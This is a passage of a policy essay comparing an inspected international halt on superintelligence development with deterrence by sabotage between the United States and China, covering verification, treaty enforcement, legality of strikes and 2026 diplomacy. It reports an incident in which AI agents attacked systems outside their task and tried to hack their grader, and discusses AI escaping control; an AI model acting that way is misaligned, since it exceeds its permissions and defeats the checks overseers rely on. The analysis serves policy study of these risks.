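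The accounts would have to be very precise, though. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips, enough to reach the draft's training limit in about three weeks. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is also much stronger against the research ban and checks on what people ask AI agents to do, because inspectors would have to examine code and conversations.

Amodo and others hope to reduce the exposure with tools that confirm a narrow claim while keeping model weights, training data and customers' information hidden. Scher, like Hendrycks and colleagues, suggests having AI review the code, though inspectors would still have to check that the company had submitted all of it. If a military site is too secret even for this, its owner could protect its secrets by switching the chips off, but would lose their computing power.

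Inspections can also reveal targets. A register of every large cluster would help a saboteur, as would an inspector's knowledge of how a site gets its power and cooling. Satellites already show where the biggest data centres are, so the register would mainly expose smaller ones. But a government that expected the treaty to collapse would have reason to leave some of them out.

MAIM has the same problem in a worse form, because it relies on spies, who take whatever they can, rather than inspectors bound by rules about what they may see and take away. A state that chooses not to harden its data centres also relies on its rival's discretion every day. Mueller observes that a state can't fully protect its AI industry and also reassure its rivals by leaving it vulnerable. Such reassurance would be especially hard for the United States, where private companies own most of the data centres and many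 of those centres could replace one another.

### How certain does a government have to be?

How much trust a government needs depends on what happens if it misjudges its rival. Fearon argues that even superintelligence probably wouldn't let its owner disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attack would need thousands of steps to go right, nobody could realistically test it, and the defender could use decoys, hide weapons at sea or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons make it very risky to invade.

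If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could miss a rival's secret project and still avoid conquest. Both strategies could then tolerate more uncertainty, because neither side would have to treat every gap in its knowledge about the other as a threat to its survival. This would ease the fear of domination, but a single undetected project could still be enough to cause a loss of control of a superintelligence, a risk on which Fearon takes no position.

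### Trust at the start and trust later on

Deterrence by sabotage needs less trust to start than a negotiated halt. Rival governments already spy on each other, and one can threaten sabotage without believing anything the other says or deliberately revealing any secrets. A halt can't start until both governments have declared most of their chips and let inspectors in.

A halt should need less trust than deterrence to last, because inspections can build confidence over time. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden project, and inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding such a project each year. If they find nothing for five years, the government should lower its estimate to just under 8%. Under deterrence, the government's information would probably get worse as companies improved their security, and one mistaken attack could destroy any confidence that had developed.

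This advantage depends on inspectors being able to find a hidden project. If good concealment cuts their chance of finding one to 5% a year, five years without a discovery would lower the government's estimate of the probability that its rival has one only from 20% at signing to about 16%.

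## Can a treaty and a threat of sabotage be combined?

The two strategies have overlapped from the start. In March 2023, two years before the MAIM proposal, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on frontier AI. MIRI's David Abecassis recalls that Yudkowsky wanted the signatories to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. Yudkowsky added that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium.

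MAIM's supporters have moved towards treaties too. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", and see escalation ladders and verification as a basis for agreements that states can enforce. Both camps ultimately want verified limits backed by a threat, but they disagree about which must come first and how much AI development to allow in the meantime.

States could combine the strategies in four main ways. They could start with threats and negotiate later, write sabotage into a treaty as a last resort, threaten each other over chips instead of AI research, or build a shared means of switching projects off.

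### Threats first, a treaty later

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to accept inspections out of fear of sabotage. They also expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. A state that already practises deterrence has spies to detect cheating and hackers or missiles to stop it. As inspections improved, states could agree on more precise limits and threaten to respond to violations.

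Iran's nuclear programme is a possible precedent for combining sabotage with a treaty. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged the programme with the Stuxnet computer worm, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from most of the sanctions. But the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran went far beyond the limits, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. The deal is also hard to attribute to sabotage, since Iran was bargaining mainly over sanctions. And Iran couldn't retaliate in kind, whereas China and the United States can each sabotage the other.

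Some early agreements would be useful whether or not a full treaty followed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests banning data centres in bunkers or submarines, and tracking every AI chip before anyone has built a secret site. Barnett and Scher also ask what kind of scare might move states from threats to an agreement. An AI system that escaped and did serious damage would give both governments a reason to stop. If one country came close to an overwhelming lead, its rival would be terrified, but the leader might want to finish rather than stop.

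Threats could also make a rival less willing to talk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. He also asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown shared the aim of containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

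Governments often exaggerate their offence before a negotiation. Still, if chip curbs produce this reaction, a public threat to bomb data centres would probably produce a worse one. The reaction to chip curbs is weaker evidence against pressure that would end as soon as both sides accepted the same limits.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) favours talks backed by heavy pressure, because Beijing seems unlikely to make strong commitments on AI safety and keep them. That is a good argument for inspections and penalties, but not for relying on promises China makes under threat, because it could break those too.

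### Pressure through trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want the United States to threaten to throttle China with trade restrictions, rather than attacks, to get a deal that binds both countries. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Their "pacing" deal would control the speed of AI development, so it could be much milder than a halt.

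Trade restrictions have big advantages over missiles. A government can tighten them gradually and lift them if it has made a mistake, and a nuclear-armed rival is much less likely to start a war over them. They also slow AI development directly. Moonshot has warned that it would release major models half as often without overseas American chips, which suggests that threatening restrictions would have some effect.

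However, the leading projects are American, and American trade restrictions don't restrain them. China's best reply would be to restrict exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025. Many electronics and car makers need these metals. Restrictions on chips also work slowly, because a rival can keep using the chips it already has.

Washington would also have to be willing to give up the restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes American policy as facing a choice between making deals with China over technology and firmly enforcing chip controls, and predicts something in between. That could be a problem for Salib's plan. If officials sell chips in return for unrelated concessions, they have less left to threaten with, and if they keep the controls no matter what China does, China gains nothing by signing.

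Another difficulty is that pressure that makes China more willing to accept a deal can make the United States less willing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country values winning the race at 100, losing at 0 and a pacing deal at 30. If China has a 40% chance of winning and its leaders ignore the risk of catastrophe, they value racing at 40 and reject the deal. Restrictions that cut their chance to 25% would make them prefer the deal, but would also raise America's chance from 60% to 75%. American leaders would then sign only if they counted the dangers of racing as a loss of more than 45, compared with more than 30 before the restrictions.

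### Sabotage as a treaty's last resort

Scher and colleagues explicitly address the possible use of force in Article XII of their draft agreement, although most arms control agreements leave it unstated. They include it because they think the agreement depends on deterrence and they want rules to prevent the misuse of force.

Under Article XII, any member may act alone if it has "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the rules in an attempt to build superintelligence, or is about to. The target can be a member, a state that has left or one that never joined. Except in an emergency, the attacker should first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

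The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and what would make it stop, and must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not take territory or try to overthrow the government. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, or if the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise the attacker if it was unnecessary or excessive.

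Under these rules, a government whose data centre lost power would know why, what else was at risk and how to end the attack. Under MAIM it might have to guess, unless the two sides had already discussed their escalation ladders. The rules also exclude the highest step on MAIM's ladder, where a state threatens targets unrelated to AI. That makes escalation less likely, but it leaves the treaty relying on sanctions and on attacks that may only delay a project. Abecassis's objection that denial is too weak to deter a determined state therefore also applies here.

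Under the draft, however, a challenge inspection needs the approval of both the United States and China, while an attack needs nobody's approval. China could veto an American inspection of a Chinese site, though the risk of an American airstrike on the site might encourage it to let the inspectors in. It would still be safer to make inspections easier than attacks, for instance by requiring a state to request an inspection before it uses force, except in an emergency. Article XII doesn't include inspections in its list of milder measures.

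The review is weak for a similar reason. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack. In the earlier draft that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the fifteen council members could condemn an attack, and the council would report to every member state. That would give a superpower more reason to check its evidence before attacking, though only the fear of embarrassment and penalties would restrain it.

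"Credible evidence" can also be abused. American and British leaders thought they had such evidence about Iraq in 2003. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days because they hope members will wait for the council to settle a dispute. They accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The promise not to retaliate may be least reliable after an act of sabotage. A state that was secretly building a superintelligence has already broken its word, and a state that was wrongly accused will feel that the attacker broke the agreement first.

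### Would such an attack be legal?

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. If another treaty conflicts with the Charter, the Charter prevails. A treaty also can't impose duties on states that haven't accepted it, so Article XII couldn't by itself make it lawful to bomb a country that never joined.

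Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone and might arrive too fast for states to wait. But Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, if there is no time for any other response. A training run would rarely meet that test, since nobody can be sure that the model will be dangerous, let alone when.

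The closest precedent, Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor, goes against Article XII. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. A defender of Article XII could answer that a country can survive waiting to see whether a rival builds a reactor, but may have no chance to defend itself against a superintelligence once it exists. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but most governments don't yet accept it.

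Scher and colleagues cite precedents to show that a state can't escape enforcement by leaving a treaty, but these support the claim less than they seem to. One is the UN resolution against North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, which came after the country withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution imposed sanctions but didn't authorise force. Another is Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. The two governments said that earlier UN resolutions authorised the bombing, but Russia and China disagreed.

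A sounder route is through the Security Council, which could declare that building a superintelligence threatens international peace and authorise force against any state that tried to build one, including a state outside the treaty. If the United States and China had already signed an agreement, they would mainly need to persuade the other three permanent members, Russia, Britain and France, not to use their vetoes. But a permanent member would probably veto the use of force against itself.

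Attacks on treaty members have a better legal basis than attacks on non-members, because a state can consent to foreign force on its territory. The African Union's founding act, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in member states in cases such as genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects when the force is used.

MAIM has the same legal problem, and no state has consented to it in advance. Since the Charter covers threats as well as attacks, even threatening a missile strike could be unlawful. The law on covert hacking is less settled. A frightened superpower might ignore the law, but legality would affect whether its allies helped and whether other states punished the target or the attacker.

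### A suspected secret cluster

Suppose American analysts notice an unfamiliar building in western China that draws 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. They estimate a 30% chance that it houses a secret superintelligence project.

Under pure deterrence, China is free to own such a building. The United States has to find out what the chips are doing, so it sends in hackers or demands a visit. China might refuse the visit even if the site is harmless, so the Americans learn little from a refusal. They could sabotage the site anyway, but they would probably be attacking an ordinary data centre. If they waited for better evidence, a real project might get months of work done.

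Under the treaty, an undeclared AI cluster of this size is a violation whatever its purpose. The United States complains, and China has five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing and the council agrees at once to an inspection, China must open the building within 24 hours of that decision. The process could take about a week.

In a week, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is three times the limit for a new model but less than 5% of what training GPT-5 took. The inspectors would therefore arrive early enough to stop a project that was starting from scratch. They might be too late if the project was improving a model that anyone can download, because the project would pass the stricter limit for older models in under six hours.

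China might veto the inspection, but the veto would itself be evidence. The table uses invented probabilities of a veto to show how much the Americans should learn from one.

| | Guilty site refuses | Innocent site refuses | Chance of guilt after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure deterrence | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Treaty | 90% | 20% | 66% |

Under deterrence, almost everyone refuses inspection, so a refusal raises the analysts' estimate only from 30% to 34%. Under the treaty, a refusal raises it to 66%. If China agrees to the inspection, the estimate falls to about 5% before the inspectors arrive.

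But at 66%, one attack in three would still hit an innocent site, in a country with nuclear weapons. The United States would do better to ask China to cut the building's power while the two governments argued. Satellites could check whether the cooling equipment had stopped, and China wouldn't have to show anyone what was inside. If China refused that too, sanctions would be the next step. A treaty wouldn't make a threat to strike China much more credible than it is under MAIM.

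The treaty would work much better if the building were in a smaller country. That country would have no veto, and it would face the United States and China together. Under MAIM, it might hope that one would protect it from the other.

### Threats over chips

Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing. States would threaten to act before anyone had the means to build a superintelligence, instead of trying to catch an intelligence recursion in progress. Chip factories take years to build, and giant data centres are visible by satellite, so a state could respond slowly and with mild measures. Abecassis accepts that the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

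If the line is set early in AI development, violations are easier to detect but sabotage is harder to justify. Few people would believe that China would risk a war over a factory whose chips mostly run chatbots. Because TSMC makes most AI processors, a Chinese threat against their production would also look like a threat against Taiwan.

It is also late to draw an early line on the size of data centres. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Colossus 2 has the capacity of more than a million H100s, while Horinger, one of China's largest sites, has the capacity of 81,000. A line at 100,000 would outlaw the largest American sites but not Horinger. A line at two million would permit every existing site, but if the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, someone would cross it in about half a year.

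A government can threaten a rival over building another data centre, but it would struggle to make the rival dismantle the ones it has. Dismantling them would take a bargain in which both sides gave something up. Once states had agreed on a limit, who had to cut back and how to count the chips, they would have most of a treaty. Abecassis's proposal therefore looks more workable as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one.

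### A shared off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher propose that countries build the ability to halt AI before they agree to use it. They call this an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that a halt would need. A government that doubts superintelligence is dangerous might still want an Off Switch to deal with terrorists or an AI emergency. The weakness of this plan is that the race continues until someone decides to stop it.

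A literal combination of the two would let states disable one another's chips remotely. Barnett and Scher ask what a "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centres would look like. A great advantage of a remote switch over a bomb is that states can reverse a mistake. If the building in western China turned out to be harmless, its owner would have lost a few days of computing instead of the whole site.

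A more ambitious plan, multi-sovereign MAIM, would put most of the world's frontier computing in a few remote sites run by an international organisation. The organisation would continue to develop AI there, prioritising safety, and would control who could use it. Member states could switch the chips off with a minority of votes, perhaps 30%, so that no majority could protect a dangerous project. Powerful states would also keep the ability to destroy the sites with missiles, in case someone took control of the organisation.

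The effect of the voting rule would depend heavily on who joined. With thirty equal members, nine could stop the work, so the United States and China together would need seven others to do so. If those two were the only members, either could switch off the chips alone, and might do so in an unrelated dispute. Companies and hospitals that depended on those chips would suffer too, unless the switch affected only training.

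The plan would reduce the pressure to race, since members would share the same AI. But it would require states to hand over far more than inspections would, and each site would be in a country whose government could send in troops or whose engineers could try to bypass the switches. The missiles are meant to discourage this, so even the most cooperative of these designs relies on a threat of attack.

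### Should data centres be secure or exposed?

The two strategies conflict most directly over security. Deterrence by sabotage works only if projects remain vulnerable to rivals, but a halt requires developers to guard their models well, because a secret project could use a stolen model. Even without a halt, MAIM's supporters want security that stops terrorists but not superpowers.

AI is closing the gap between criminals and a superpower's hackers. The best freely downloadable models are only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so within a year criminals may be able to exploit a weakness that only a superpower's hackers can exploit today.

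Supporters of a combination can reply that a developer could guard its model weights against theft while leaving its buildings above ground, far from cities and within reach of missiles. Terrorists then couldn't copy the model, but a rival state could still destroy the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja object mainly to hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which still allows ordinary protection against thieves.

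This reply works for missiles but less well for hacking, because the defences that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs. If networks were properly secured, only the threat of missiles would remain. A treaty can reduce this problem by giving inspectors official access, and perhaps a shared switch, in place of hacking. A developer could then defend its network against everyone else. States would need secure networks and visible buildings, and a ban on bunkers would be compatible with both.

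### Inspectors and target lists

Inspections could also make attacks easier. Scher and colleagues want the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives, including inspection results and the register of chips, unfiltered to the United States and China. Each would therefore have a detailed guide to the other's AI industry and to every other member's.

Iraq made this complaint in the 1990s. Newspapers reported in early 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. By then, the United States and Britain had already bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox, and Iraq never let that inspection agency back in. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for enforcing an agreement, but it also suggests that a state may refuse inspections if it thinks they help its enemies choose targets.

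Defenders of the treaty can reply that an honest member should have little to fear while the agreement holds. It would have more to fear if the agreement collapsed. Negotiators could reduce that risk by having each state deposit a sealed list of the smaller sites that satellites miss. Only the entries that inspectors picked at random would be opened. Floor plans and details of power supplies could stay at the site, where inspectors could consult them but not take them away.

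## Are the United States and China moving towards either strategy?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies called for AI development to slow down. Two weeks later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks. Neither step is a halt. In a slowdown, companies would still build more capable AI, but more slowly. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and exchanges of information, make rivals less likely to misread each other but don't limit what they build.

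### What the company leaders promised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to make the call, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that since about the summer AI had been improving much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

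*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. The companies committed to much less. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that companies would control such audits until they made the terms firm and public. The rest of Amodei's plan depends on companies coordinating with government help and on an agreement with China.

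None of this was meant to lead to a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman also said it didn't mean stopping. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. MIRI's researchers would answer the first reason by including China in the halt, but they disagree with him that companies can build powerful AI safely.

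The second essay also specifies how long the delays would last. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

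Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and under the proposed law the total would be between 360 and 540 days. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

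Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. That lead is a few months, so even the slowdown he wants, which is far milder than a halt, would probably need China's cooperation or a much longer American lead.

The White House preferred to leave safety to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

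### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Afterwards their governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese State Council's text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, uses only "AI" in the same places.

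The agreement doesn't restrain either country's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement. For these reasons, Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures were useful in the Cold War, but this one was still vague two months later, when neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

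Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement concerns military uses of AI, so a country could keep it while building a superintelligence. It would also be hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether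 an officer weighed a decision or just approved a machine's suggestion.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on managing AI safety but gives no details of the guardrails.

According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei has ranked the agreements governments could make on AI from easiest to hardest. The table compares his list with what the United States and China have announced.

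| Possible agreement, from easiest to hardest | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | A promise to involve humans in major military decisions |
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | A plan to exchange testing methods |
| Limit the speed at which AI improves itself | No commitment |
| Slow AI development substantially, or pause it | No commitment |

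MIRI's halt would go further than anything on this list, since it would also ban training runs like many that companies carried out years ago. Scher and colleagues sketched a hypothetical route to this halt. It includes secure channels between officials, which the two countries are now setting up, but also tracking chips and exchanging confidential reports on data centres, which the announced talks don't cover.

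Both governments have also said they intend to compete. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi has put more emphasis on control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with a halt, but equally compatible with building AI as fast as possible and promising to supervise it. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports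 that China also described the dialogue in September as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which does little to suggest that China wants to limit it.

### Is sabotage already part of policy?

None of the summit statements described here threatens an attack on an AI project or sets a red line for AI research. This is weak evidence about whether either government has covert plans for such an attack. It is better evidence about deterrence, because a threat deters only a rival who has heard it, though either government could have made one privately.

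The most relevant official doctrine is the American warning of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, which would discourage sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney find this warning in the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review. Disabling the power plants around a data centre might reach that threshold, but spoiling a training run would presumably fall well below it.

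MAIM's supporters can reply that states are already on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. They spy on each other, and stealing a model can partly substitute for sabotage. Export controls also leave a rival with less computing power, much as damage to its data centres would. The US Commerce Department tightened the controls again three days before the Shenzhen summit.

But deterrence has to be conditional, so that the target knows what to stop doing. China would probably keep stealing American models even if the United States gave up on superintelligence, because the models are valuable anyway. The United States has not offered to lift its chip controls if China promises not to attempt an intelligence recursion. According to AsiaOne, Bessent argued that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is a reason to keep the controls whatever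 China does.

Theft also affects the race differently from sabotage. It speeds up the thief instead of slowing the victim, which leaves two states close to superintelligence instead of one. Chip controls restrain the country that is behind, whereas MAIM depends mainly on restraining the leader. Mazarr notes that Hendrycks and colleagues place chip controls under nonproliferation, which their strategy treats separately from deterrence.

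The United States and China have much of what they would need for deterrence by sabotage, including spies, hackers and missiles, but they don't seem to be using it to deter anyone from building superintelligence.

### Racing behind stronger defences

Some Americans would reject both a halt and mutual vulnerability, and would rather race while hardening data centres and threatening retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney outline, without endorsing, a version in which the United States would also hide its projects' progress so that China couldn't judge where or when to strike.

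The attraction of racing to superintelligence is that the United States might win. Under a bargain based on MAIM, it would lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

People who favour racing also think that a slowdown would help their adversaries. After Amodei's first essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that less scrupulous rivals would catch up, and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz observed at the time that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

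Defenders of a halt reply that winning is worthless if the winner can't control what it has built. This is a strong reply to anyone who takes loss of control seriously, but it won't persuade someone who thinks American engineers will solve the problem in time. Supporters of MAIM would say that secrecy and fortification give China a reason to attack before the defences are ready. A three-month lead also makes racing less attractive because it leaves the leader little time to be careful.

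The United States aims to stay ahead in AI but has not yet adopted the security and secrecy that would help it do so. Most AI companies have weak security, and they advertise their progress to customers and investors instead of hiding it.

### Riding out the danger

In Cold War language, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. They would make American AI infrastructure resilient and develop defences against the new weapons that AI might give an adversary. Since nobody knows how AI will develop, they want the United States to keep its options open and avoid disaster whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

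A big advantage of this approach is that the United States could start alone. It would not require China's agreement, as a halt does, or a willingness to start a war, as the most escalatory steps of MAIM do. It would also address what Frelinger and Mueller see as the source of the danger, the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or attack.

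However, resilience against China doesn't protect against an American AI system that escapes its makers' control. It could even make such a system harder to switch off, because backups and scattered sites would hinder a shutdown as well as sabotage. This would be the main objection from defenders of a halt. Supporters of MAIM would add that China can't tell a data centre hardened to prevent war from one hardened to protect a bid for dominance.

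Rideout is therefore most convincing to someone who worries more about war than about loss of control, and who doubts that superintelligence would make defence hopeless.

### Promising not to attack

Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium adds diplomacy to resilience. Both countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would use new AI capabilities with restraint so that neither expected the other to subjugate it. They would also protect the rest of society through better cybersecurity, more robust infrastructure and disaster recovery plans.

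The strategy reflects a different view of the danger. Mazarr expects gradual progress and thinks the benefits of superintelligence would take years to appear, because scientists would still have to validate discoveries, factories would have to make the products, and fields like biology are too complicated for intelligence alone to master quickly. Meanwhile, many separate accidents and attacks would do harm, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or an AI system that caused damage by itself. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident fits this description fairly well, since no foreign government was behind it and threats to bomb a rival's data centres wouldn't have prevented it.

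Mazarr objects to enforced limits in general, not just to MAIM, because they may encourage secrecy and arms racing. He takes this point from a summary of his strategy that he asked ChatGPT to write. Defenders of a halt would answer that inspections exist to reduce secrecy, and could add that his plan leaves everyone moving towards a technology that nobody knows how to control. Supporters of MAIM would doubt that a promise not to attack would hold once one side was about to pull far ahead.

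Mazarr concedes that leaders might think differently if a single, profound threshold appeared. The evidence on whether one will appear is mixed. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry, progress may be less gradual than Mazarr expects. But models still do badly at inventing new methods, which supports Mazarr for now.

Present policy looks most like Mazarr's approach. The two governments talk and offer some reassurance while they keep investing and spying, but the main element missing is the promise not to attack. Such a promise would be a natural subject for the new dialogue, and it would directly contradict MAIM. It would also be hard to reconcile with a treaty that allowed members to bomb a cheater's data centres, unless the promise lapsed when someone broke the rules.

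### What would have to change?

Leaders would agree to a halt only if they concluded that being safe is worth more than being ahead. Evidence could persuade some people who now oppose a halt. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An AI accident that killed many people could persuade governments more quickly. A halt already has some support in the US Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

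The talks would also have to move from testing methods to chips and data centres. Defining a serious incident and deciding who answers the hotline would be useful first steps, but they would be just as useful without a halt. It would be a better sign of progress towards a halt if the two governments told each other how many AI chips they have, or tried out inspection equipment together. Wagman's looser pact, with agreed warning signs, is closer to the present talks than MIRI's draft is, and might come first.

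Washington would also have to decide whether its chip controls are open to negotiation. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls, but Salib and Goldstein argue that China won't accept permanent second place. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already see the November restrictions as a test of the improvement in relations. The controls may also be losing their value in negotiations. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own.

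Deterrence by sabotage would instead require leaders to see the largest training runs or data centres as something close to an act of war, and to be confident enough in that view to risk an actual war. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres may have made such attacks a little easier to imagine, but they came after a war had started and had nothing to do with superintelligence.

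China would then have to tell the United States which kinds of AI research it wouldn't tolerate, which it could do through the new dialogue. The United States would have to leave its data centres exposed to a rival, even though its officials describe the American lead as the country's best defence. A president seems unlikely to choose that openly, but slow progress on security might leave the data centres exposed for a while anyway.

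A negotiated halt needs months or years of preparation, while threats of sabotage could begin within days of a frightening breakthrough. If an American company announced tomorrow that its AI was designing its own successors without human help, Beijing could threaten sabotage that week, but inspectors would still have no agreed list of buildings to visit.
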